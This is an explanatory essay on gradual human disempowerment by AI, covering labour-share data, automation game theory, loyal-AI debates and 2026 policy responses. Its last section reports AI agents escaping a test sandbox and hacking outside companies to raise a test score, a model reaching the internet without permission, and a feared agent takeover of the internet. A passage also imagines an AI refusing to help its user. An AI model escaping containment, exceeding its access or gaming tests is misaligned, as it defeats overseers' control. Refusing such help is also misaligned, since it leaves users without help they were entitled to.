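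Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people control a smaller share of the economy even if they grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even their basic needs. For example, suppose people receive and spend all of an economy's income of 100. The economy then grows tenfold, but AI systems come to control four-fifths of the spending. People now have 200, so they are twice as rich but direct only a fifth of the economy. If AI companies then bid the prices of land and energy up fourfold, people can afford only half as much of either as they could at the start, and further increases could lead to absolute disempowerment.

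### Why noticing might not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment could weaken the tools people would use to stop it. This is their reply to the objection that people would see it happening and act together. Strikes achieve little if AI can do the strikers' work, and protests achieve little if the police can predict and prevent them. Ministers who rely on AI to draft and explain laws may struggle to judge whether they rely on it too much. The researchers conclude that the process could damage a society's usual means of correcting its mistakes and cause harms that people can't easily recognise in advance.

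This would be an important difference from the historical cases. Canada's government could close the cod fishery at any time, and rising carbon dioxide doesn't stop a parliament from taxing fuel. The closest precedent is an industry that uses its profits to fight regulation, as the makers of leaded petrol did. They eventually lost, partly because the courts and some scientists didn't depend on them.

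The claim that people would lose the means to correct the problem is also the least tested part of the argument, because no society has yet run without needing most of its people. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Is there an equivalent of the carbon dioxide record?

Scientists have measured carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa since 1958. Each measurement is a single number that they can compare with a known pre-industrial level, and physics explains why a higher number means more warming. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such reference point for many of the systems they want to measure. They propose a range of indicators rather than a single number.

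| Proposed indicator | Nearest existing measurement | What it mainly shows |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | US Bureau of Labor Statistics, every quarter | How income is divided, not who decides |
| AI's share of national income | No official series | – |
| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | Surveys of whether firms use AI | Use |
| Share of popular content that AI creates | Occasional estimates | Use |
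| Relationships between people and AI | Studies of chatbot users and conversations | Use, and some loss of personal judgement |
| AI's role in law, policy and security | No regular series | – |
| Whether democratic processes affect outcomes | Yearly ratings of democracy | Loss of influence from any cause |

The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects some of these figures. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper with Kulveit, described plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. An index would still depend on its component figures, most of which don't measure influence directly.

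### Pay and jobs

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the United States, it fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

AI can't explain most of that decline, which began decades ago. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) names weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad as causes. The latest figures are also too uncertain to show a small effect from AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported 52.9% for the second quarter but called 53.0% a record low three months later, so it had presumably revised the earlier figure upwards.

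A falling labour share also doesn't show that people as a whole are losing influence, because income that doesn't go to workers goes mostly to owners, who are people too. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to count AI's share separately from both labour and capital.

Employment data give a more specific signal. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in jobs exposed to AI, such as customer service, was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

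Economists disagree about the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Central banks in both countries were raising interest rates for much of that year, and ChatGPT appeared only in November, so the timing doesn't settle the cause. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap has kept widening since August 2025, almost a year after the US Federal Reserve began cutting rates, so interest rates alone look like a poor explanation.

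Even if AI caused the whole gap, human managers would still decide whom to hire. The gap would show that some companies need fewer young people, an early step in the argument, but not that people have lost control of those companies.

### Adoption, code and research

The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The survey counts a firm that uses AI to write advertisements the same as one that lets AI choose investments, so it measures how many firms use AI but not how much authority AI has.

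Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its software in May 2026. The post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* explains why such a figure is hard to interpret. People who have AI write all their code may have lost control of their work, or may be getting more of what they want.

Anthropic's estimate of who leads its research comes closer to measuring influence, because leading a project involves deciding how to do it. In September 2026, the company said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But people still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. An outside body would need to repeat the measurement before anyone could compare laboratories or rely on the trend.

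### What people hand over to chatbots

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that individuals were giving up their own judgement. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used Claude to classify 1.5 million of its conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, or in which users let Claude make moral judgements or personal decisions for them.

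Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying the words weren't really theirs.

The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did afterwards. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and mention it.

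Risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. A change in who gave ratings could explain the rise. Users also rated risky conversations higher than average, so a company that waited for complaints would miss much of the problem.

These figures concern individual judgement, not influence over society. Someone who thinks clearly may still have no bargaining power, and holding a false belief doesn't stop anyone from voting. Sharma and colleagues describe the loss of influence in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent and more structural than what their own study measured.

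Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, found that most heavy users feel more capable. The researchers, some of them at Google, interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One woman kept using her chatbot even after it failed to produce a promised presentation hours before she met investors.

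Few participants felt they had gained any power over larger institutions. A German actor described feeling powerless to affect what AI would do to society. The sample was small and included only people who had chosen to use AI heavily, so it can't establish how common these feelings are. Still, it shows that the same person can feel more in control of daily life and less in control of society.

### Would people put up with it?

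Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one treat people as onlookers. He points out that the scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI.

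Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between the European Union, China and the United States, because their laws and institutions differ. If enough people believe a prediction that AI is about to take over, they may stop or redirect its development before it does. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth, worldwide slide into disempowerment less plausible. But resistance doesn't guarantee success. The machine-breakers noticed the threat at once, but the British government sent soldiers against them. The screenwriters won limits on AI largely because studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

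### Is a smaller share a loss?

Other sceptics accept that people may lose relative power but doubt that this must harm them. Economic growth can make everyone richer while one group's share shrinks. Retired people already live on savings and investments without working, and the law protects individuals who could never defend themselves against everyone else. On this view, people could live well in an economy that AI mostly runs, as long as their property rights hold. Some would also count the interests of AI systems, if they can have any.

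Both sides cite the British aristocracy, which lost its dominance after the Industrial Revolution. Sceptics point out that aristocrats didn't have to become poorer for others to become richer. Duvenaud instead concludes that aristocrats gained little of the new wealth despite their land and political connections. The history supports both views in part, since families that owned land in central London or above coal seams often did very well, while many that depended on farm rents had to sell land after grain prices fell in the 1870s.

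The disagreement depends on whether property rights would last if their owners produced nothing that the rest of the economy needed. Duvenaud admits that he has no conclusive argument that people couldn't collect a small share of the wealth forever. But he thinks they would be very vulnerable, because they would depend on institutions they neither ran nor understood.

Another hope is that AI systems would represent their users faithfully. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the objection that advanced AI would help people solve the problem. Such a system could read a thousand-page bill, warn its user about a harmful clause and help organise opposition. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing such representatives.

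Duvenaud doubts that governments would let citizens have AI systems powerful enough to organise effective protests. Even an AI that represents someone loyally can only bargain with what that person has to offer, just as a good lawyer can't win a pay rise for someone whose employer no longer needs them. But loyal AI could make people's loss of influence much easier to notice, provided companies didn't train it to tell users what they like to hear.

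### What people could see early

Job losses are probably the easiest part to see. They affect identifiable people who have good reason to complain. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) also describes a dashboard that tracks employment monthly by age and exposure to AI. If AI began replacing experienced workers too, economists would probably know within a year, though they might still argue about the cause.

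People would find it much harder to recognise that they were losing influence if their incomes were rising. Duvenaud expects the early stages to look good for most people, with cheaper goods and politicians who get better advice. 80,000 Hours points out that the first companies and governments to rely on AI would see this as success, and their rivals would copy them. Good catches hid the decline of northern cod in a similar way. American workers' share of income reached a record low in 2026, while their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, was 1.0% higher than a year earlier.

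The transfer of decisions may leave even less trace. Suppose three people at a bank approve loans by majority vote. If an AI system replaces one of them, the other two can still outvote it, but if a second system replaces another, the two systems can approve a loan without the remaining person's consent. Customers may notice no difference. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* recommends tracking how many people belong to the groups that can settle a decision, and checking whether organisations could return those decisions to people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect small losses of control until they had given up their authority.

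*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes testing human oversight directly, by sending supervisors cases they ought to reject and seeing whether they do. Counting supervisors isn't enough if they approve whatever the AI suggests. A hospital could slip 20 wrong diagnoses into the ones its doctors check. If the doctors caught 18 one year and 6 the next, the hospital would know that their oversight had weakened, even if doctors still signed every form.

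Such tests need to start early because some changes can't be measured later. Scientists can use air bubbles in old ice to work out how much carbon dioxide the air held long before 1958, and economists will be able to use payroll records to do much the same for jobs. But a signature on an old form won't show whether the doctor made the decision or only approved an AI's.

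## Is AI-driven disempowerment a commons dilemma at all?

Measuring people's loss of influence would help only if they could then do something about it, and their options depend on why AI keeps replacing them. In a commons dilemma, everyone would gain if everyone showed restraint. But if some people get lasting benefits from AI replacing others, restraint would leave them worse off, so they would have good reason to oppose it.

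### What would people be using up?

Consumer demand is one candidate for the shared resource. Companies need customers, and most customers get their money from wages that other companies pay. Demand is rival, because the $10 someone spends on lunch in one café isn't available to the café next door. It is also hard to exclude companies from it, since a company that employs nobody can still sell to other companies' workers. Some nineteenth-century mine owners did exclude other sellers, by paying wages in tokens that only the company shop accepted.

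Selling lunch doesn't use up demand the way fishing uses up fish, because the café passes the money on to staff and suppliers. Demand shrinks when a company stops paying wages and nobody else spends the money it saves.

Workers' bargaining power fits the model of a commons dilemma less well. It is closer to a public good for workers. When the threat of a strike raises pay across an industry, one worker's raise doesn't reduce the others', and workers outside the union often get the raise too. Employers would have to hold back to preserve this power, but they gain when workers are easier to replace. Workers can still face a commons dilemma among themselves. For example, a translator paid to correct machine translations earns money now but helps improve a system that may replace all translators.

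Shared standards of knowledge, such as the expectation that someone has checked a published figure, are also a public good. One reader can rely on a reference book without making it less useful to the next. But people can weaken these standards by publishing unchecked material, much as factories pollute the air.

### Ten firms that share their customers

The most detailed case for a commons dilemma concerns demand. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models competing firms that choose how many workers to replace with AI.

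Suppose ten firms sell the same product and each has 1,000 jobs that pay $50,000 a year. AI can do each job for $15,000 a year, so a firm saves $35,000 for each worker it replaces. A displaced worker recovers 30% of their old income, or $15,000, and loses $35,000. Workers spend half their income on the firms' product, so each displaced worker reduces the ten firms' combined sales by $17,500 a year.

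These amounts follow the ratios in the paper's main illustration. Firms also have to pay to fit AI into their operations. In this example, that cost rises steadily from almost nothing for the easiest job to $70,000 for the hardest.

When one firm replaces a worker, it loses only a tenth of the $17,500, or $1,750, and its rivals lose the rest. The model gives these results:

- Each competing firm automates (s − ℓ/N) / k = (35,000 − 1,750) / 70,000 = 47.5% of jobs.
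- The joint profit of all ten is highest at (s − ℓ) / k = (35,000 − 17,500) / 70,000 = 25%.

Here s is the saving per job, ℓ is the sales lost per displaced worker, N is the number of firms, and k is the friction parameter, the cost of integrating AI into the hardest job. A monopolist would also choose 25%, because it would bear the whole loss of sales. More competition makes the problem worse. Two firms would each automate 37.5% of jobs, and a hundred would each automate almost 50%.

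The table shows how one firm's yearly profit changes, compared with a world in which no firm automates.

| | Other nine automate 25% | Other nine automate 47.5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| This firm automates 25% | +$2.19 million | −$1.36 million |
| This firm automates 47.5% | +$3.96 million | +$0.42 million |

The firm earns $1.77 million more by automating 47.5%, whatever the others do. But when all ten do so, each gains only $0.42 million instead of $2.19 million. Workers' total income also falls, by 17.5% if the firms stop at 25% and by 33% if they reach 47.5%.

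Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that every firm foresees all this. Foresight doesn't change what a firm does, because its rivals' decisions affect how much it earns but not which choice earns it the most. A firm that had promised to stop at 25% would still gain by breaking its promise. If five of the ten firms merged their decisions, they would stop at 37.5%, but the other five would carry on as before.

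Repeated dealings can keep fishers from overfishing, but the researchers doubt that they would restrain firms' use of AI. Firms can't easily see how much of a rival's work AI does, and a firm that has dismissed its staff and bought new systems can't quickly reverse the decision.

They therefore favour a Pigouvian tax. In the example, the tax on each automated job would be $15,750, the loss that automating it imposes on the firm's nine rivals. The saving per job would fall to $19,250, and each firm would stop automating at 25%. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the loss of sales and so the tax needed later.

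A tax on profits wouldn't have this effect, because a firm that keeps 80% of its profit still earns the most by automating 47.5%. A universal basic income would help people who lost their jobs, but it would raise firms' sales by the same amount however much they automated, so it wouldn't change their decisions. Sharing profits with workers would reduce the excess but not eliminate it. The automation tax has practical problems too. The authorities would have to find out how many jobs AI had replaced in each firm, and firms might move the work abroad.

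### How much depends on the assumptions?

The result depends heavily on what happens to displaced workers. If they soon earned as much as before, sales wouldn't fall, and ten competing firms would automate 50% of jobs, as a monopolist would. If workers recovered 70% of their income instead of 30%, the firms would automate 49%, compared with a joint optimum of 39%. If workers' new jobs paid more than their old ones, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

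Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a loss of income is more likely, because people laid off in the past suffered large, lasting falls in earnings. This evidence only partly supports their assumption, because total spending also depends on new jobs that go to other people.

The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the product. If they spent half, as workers do with their wages, the ten firms would still automate about 45%. The excess hardly shrinks because integration costs use up nearly all the savings from the last jobs that each firm automates, so owners have little extra to spend. But firms pay those costs to engineers and AI companies, and the model leaves out whatever they spend on the product.

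Assuming a single sector can overstate the problem or understate it. Few people spend half their income on one industry's product. If workers spent 10% of their income on it, the firms would automate 49.5% of jobs, not far above their joint optimum of 45%. The researchers reply that a single sector understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in every other. That is a fair point, but a whole economy also has ways to replace lost demand. Owners' savings can pay for new factories, and central banks can cut interest rates when spending falls.

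Some of what the firms lose also goes to their customers. In the basic model, the firms produce as much as before and the price falls, so anyone who still has money can buy the product more cheaply. The calculation of harm includes profits and wages but not this saving.

The researchers expect the clearest sign of the trap to be falling profits during mass layoffs. They acknowledge that layoffs aren't yet large enough to produce this effect, and that it may stay too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough.

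Even if every assumption held, the model would explain why firms automate too much, which isn't the same as disempowerment. Suppose AI became easier to integrate, so that even the hardest job cost only $17,500 to automate. The ten firms would then automate every job, but so would a monopolist. Workers would lose all their jobs without any commons dilemma among the firms.

### Unchecked answers

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, finds a similar dilemma in how people use AI answers. Suppose ten analysts each add an AI-written entry to a shared database. Checking an entry takes its author 60 minutes, but if it goes unchecked, each of the ten later loses an average of 20 minutes to confusion. An author who skips the check therefore saves 60 minutes and loses 20, but if all ten skip it, each saves 60 minutes and loses 200 to the ten unchecked entries.

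Hila argues that such habits can become locked in, as inferior technologies sometimes do once most people use them. The remedies are institutions that set standards and communication between users. In 2023, for example, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In the database example, any penalty worth more than 40 minutes of the user's time would make checking the better choice.

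The argument is theoretical, and it fits some settings better than others. A programmer whose own software crashes has a strong reason to check the code, but someone who posts an article anonymously has very little reason to check what it says.

### Five conditions for a trap

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proposes a general test. A situation is a "structural tragedy" if it meets five conditions:

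1. Several parties decide independently.
2. Each can hold back or seek an advantage, and its choice affects the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. All would be better off if all held back.
5. Agreements are hard to enforce.

Dasdan concludes that AI development meets all five conditions, and scores it as far harder to coordinate than climate change or nuclear weapons. This is a preliminary working paper, and the score depends on judgements about how strongly each condition applies. The list is useful mainly for locating disagreement. Few people would dispute that AI meets the first two conditions, but under the rival accounts it does not meet the third and fourth.

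These structures are easy to confuse. Dasdan's paper, for example, counts bank runs as structural tragedies, but in the standard economic model, a depositor who expects others to leave their money in the bank does best to leave it there too. A bank run therefore does not meet the third condition and is closer to an assurance game. Governments largely prevent such runs by insuring deposits, which reassures depositors without punishing anyone.

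### Some people may gain for good

The fourth condition fails if some people do better when nobody holds back. In the ten-firm example, the company that supplies the AI earns $15,000 for each automated job. The tax would cut its sales from about $71 million to $37.5 million, so it would have good reason to oppose the tax even if all ten firms wanted it.

Workers and owners also disagree about how much automation is best. In the example, owners as a group do best at 25% automation, but a government that weighted a dollar of wages the same as a dollar of profit would allow none. An agreement among the firms would prevent automation above 25% but would not resolve this conflict.

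Some critics of Kulveit and colleagues expect power to concentrate among AI's owners rather than humans losing it altogether. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people will stop earning wages, but finds the argument for economic disempowerment unconvincing as stated. In an online discussion of the Kulveit paper, one co-author remarked that many chief executives already understand little of what happens in their companies. A critic replied that shareholders still get the profits, and asked how they would lose their purchasing power and why a politician couldn't win an election by opposing a system that was visibly starving voters.

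That reply holds only if property rights last, and it is little reassurance to people who own no shares. If those people lose influence because a few owners gain it, a clearer forecast could even strengthen the owners' opposition to change by showing them how much they stand to gain.

### Rival states and nervous companies

States may hand military decisions to AI because they fear that a rival will do so first. This could be a two-player commons dilemma if each state would most like to be ahead but prefers mutual restraint to a race. It would be an assurance game if each preferred mutual restraint even to being ahead. If one state would rather race than accept equality, no agreement would suit both.

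An arms race involves far fewer parties than a fishery or a consumer market, so each can watch the others and respond. But software is harder to watch than a missile silo, because a satellite can't photograph how often a general follows a computer's advice. Dasdan adds that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were because the same AI serves civilian and military purposes and is cheap to acquire.

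Dasdan's main evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using no drones to using thousands a month within two years, despite international talks on limiting such weapons. The war shows how fast military technology can spread, but it is weak evidence about what rivals would do in peacetime, because countries already at war have unusually little reason to hold back.

Companies might also be in an assurance game. A developer that fears losing control of its own systems may be hurrying only because it expects its competitors to hurry, and may prefer to slow down if they slow down too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas deny that this describes automation, because each firm in their model would keep automating even if the others stopped.

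Companies' statements can't settle whether AI-driven disempowerment is a commons dilemma. Even a company in a commons dilemma can promise to slow down if others do, because it gives up nothing until they act. A better test is whether the company holds back once it has good evidence that its rivals have stopped.

### Would loyal AI solve the problem?

People might also lose influence because the organisations and AI systems that are supposed to serve them pursue other aims. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. It doesn't require competition, since the owners of a monopoly or the voters in a state without rivals could lose control too.

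Jan Kulveit debated this online with Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, who argued that the problem wouldn't threaten humanity's survival if each AI system faithfully served its user. People could ask their AI how a proposed change would affect their influence, and reject changes that would leave them powerless. Shareholders and voters would have AI representatives, and could use votes and courts against organisations that acted against their interests. Greenblatt expected people's ordinary desire to keep power to be enough, even without coordination, though he didn't think his argument was airtight. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power.

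Kulveit replied that this overestimates how much control individuals have even now. Prime ministers and chief executives often serve the institutions they nominally lead, and get money and status in return. He also doubted that AI would help people challenge those institutions. He imagined a polite system that confirms that its user is losing power and needs to reform the government, but says its overseers won't let it help and offers mental health advice instead.

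Another participant in the discussion imagined a contest between two teams of people and AI, in which only the team that is more powerful at the end of the week survives. One team tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that people must stay in charge. The first team probably wins, but its people are no longer in charge. Greenblatt had already said that handing decisions to AI is fine in itself, and that what matters is who gets to spend the profits.

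The two sides were partly discussing different problems. Loyal AI is a good remedy for disloyal agents, but it doesn't by itself change the incentives in a commons dilemma. In the ten-firm example, a perfectly loyal AI would advise each owner to automate 47.5% of jobs, because that is best for that owner. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also considered giving each worker an AI that bargains with the employer, but concluded that this couldn't eliminate the excess automation, since much of the damage falls on rival firms that aren't part of the bargain.

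Loyal AI could still help people draft a law or detect cheating. One of Kulveit's co-authors said the open question was whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Clever diplomats might find an agreement that people had missed, or better ways to threaten one another.

### When delegating helps the others

Adopting AI may also benefit people who don't use it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how AI assistance affects a group by having 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Players valued coloured chips differently, so a trade could benefit both sides. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help: an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own plan, or a delegate that made the move itself. Players could always choose to act without the AI.

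In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved about 54% of the greatest possible gain. Groups that could use the delegate did about 8 percentage points better, while the adviser and the coach made little difference. Even players who never let the delegate make an offer for them earned about 22% more than players in the earlier study. The researchers suggest this is because other players' AI made better offers, which benefited everyone.

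Neither gain was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The players who didn't delegate had chosen not to, so they may have been better bargainers to begin with. In the adviser games, about as many AI-assisted trades succeeded, but players who made their own offers gained nothing, which suggests that self-selection explains at least part of the result.

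The game could also produce few of the harms that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because both sides had to agree to every trade and nobody could lose a job. It does show how adoption could be too slow rather than too fast. Only 19% of players wanted the delegate for future games, while 44% wanted the adviser, and many of those who wanted the adviser said they valued staying in control. If delegating really does help others, each person who refuses makes the group slightly poorer.

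*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether delegation makes people more or less cooperative. It cites models in which a small share of AI agents that always cooperate is enough to keep people cooperating. Such agents would lose out to free riders, which their owners might not want.

Several of these structures could operate at once. A commons dilemma may explain part of the pressure on firms to automate. But a conflict over distribution fits large-scale job losses at least as well, because workers could lose their jobs even if firms coordinated perfectly. The principal–agent account better explains how people could lose control of decisions inside a single organisation.

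| Structure | What it predicts | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Commons dilemma | Firms keep automating even as their profits suffer, but would welcome a rule that bound them all. | A tax on automation, or a binding limit |
| Conflict over distribution | Owners of AI keep gaining and oppose limits, even ones that bind everyone. | Taxes on profits, wider ownership, or compensation for those who lose |
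| Arms race between states | States hand over military decisions fastest when they fear a strong rival. | A treaty with inspections |
| Assurance game | Companies or states slow down once they have good evidence that others have. | Shared information, and commitments that take effect together |
| Agents escaping their principals | Owners and voters lose control even where there is no competition. | Audits, the power to reverse decisions, and loyal AI |
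| No dilemma | People who don't use AI gain when others do. | Wider access to AI, or subsidies for using it |

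## How have governments and companies responded to warnings about AI so far?

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. But in November, it announced that it was delaying training its next model. By then OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had paused training at least twice after its AI systems got into places they weren't supposed to reach.

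| Date in 2026 | Response | Main reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause | Competition |
| June | President Trump encourages companies to give the government early access to new models | Cybersecurity |
| 28 July | AI company employees ask for ways to slow AI development | AI speeding up its own development |
| July and August | OpenAI pauses training | Its systems broke into other companies |
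| September | OpenAI pauses again | A model got onto the internet without permission |
| 25 September | The US and China agree to hold talks on AI | Risks that both countries face |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | A run of safety failures |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks | Safeguards below the standard it wanted |

### Pauses after break-ins

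In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside reviews. The company argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saw little sense in promising to act alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word.

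Five months later, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment. They hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August the company was still holding back its most advanced training and had moved resources to safety. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, and the company said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

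*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. If the report is right, OpenAI could have acted when its own staff raised concerns, but it did not act until after the break-in.

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signers wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed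 the idea but placed the need "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he thinks could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

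Anthropic's November delay also counts against the idea that only incidents lead to restraint. Amodei described the delay as proactive (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will also try waiting 14 days before using it to help build more capable ones.

But the delay came after months of incidents across the industry, so it is hard to know whether Anthropic would have acted without them. The pause is also partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, though Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its security hasn't improved enough by January.

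### What governments have agreed to

The Trump administration has mostly encouraged AI companies rather than restrained them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order meant to protect companies from differing state laws. Trump's June 2026 order encouraged developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts set this period at 90 days.

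On 29 September, Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI, and later that day he signed the White House accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. His vice-president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

Each company that signed the "super intelligence" accord agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. These steps aren't legally enforceable for now, though The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes a line that leaves open making them law. The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's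 *US AI accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The accord may still be partly enforceable. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break public promises. But the commission would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise as vague as having "robust internal controls".

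Binding rules have come from the states. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar one. Both laws came before the break-ins of 2026, so legislators didn't wait for an incident. But the laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing rather than slow down.

The United States and China agreed in September to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. If one country's AI agents strayed into the other's infrastructure, the channel could help by letting that country's government explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. An investor points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that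 the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Rules on replacing people

An incident channel doesn't help with changes that never produce an incident, and the accord doesn't cover them either. Amodei's main fear in September was also of something sudden, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet.

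Some leaders have spoken about the slower danger. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November that AI development must preserve "humanity's control over its own future", and proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the talks with China to cover ways to keep humans in charge of decisions. Lotz reports that some Anthropic employees expect people to hand authority to AI safely, an idea Amodei has rejected. None of these statements limits what a company or government may delegate to AI today.

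The measures that do limit the replacement of people are mostly narrower and older. Automation taxes, the remedy in the ten-firm example, have made little progress. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in 2017. That year, South Korea decided to reduce a tax break for companies that invest in automation. This imposed no new tax, though newspapers called it the first robot tax.

Workers have sometimes won direct limits on how employers use automation. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, and their next contract restricted port automation. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, an arbitration panel ruled that a company couldn't lawfully dismiss a man just because AI had taken over his work. The dockworkers, like the American screenwriters in 2023, succeeded because their employers still needed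 them.

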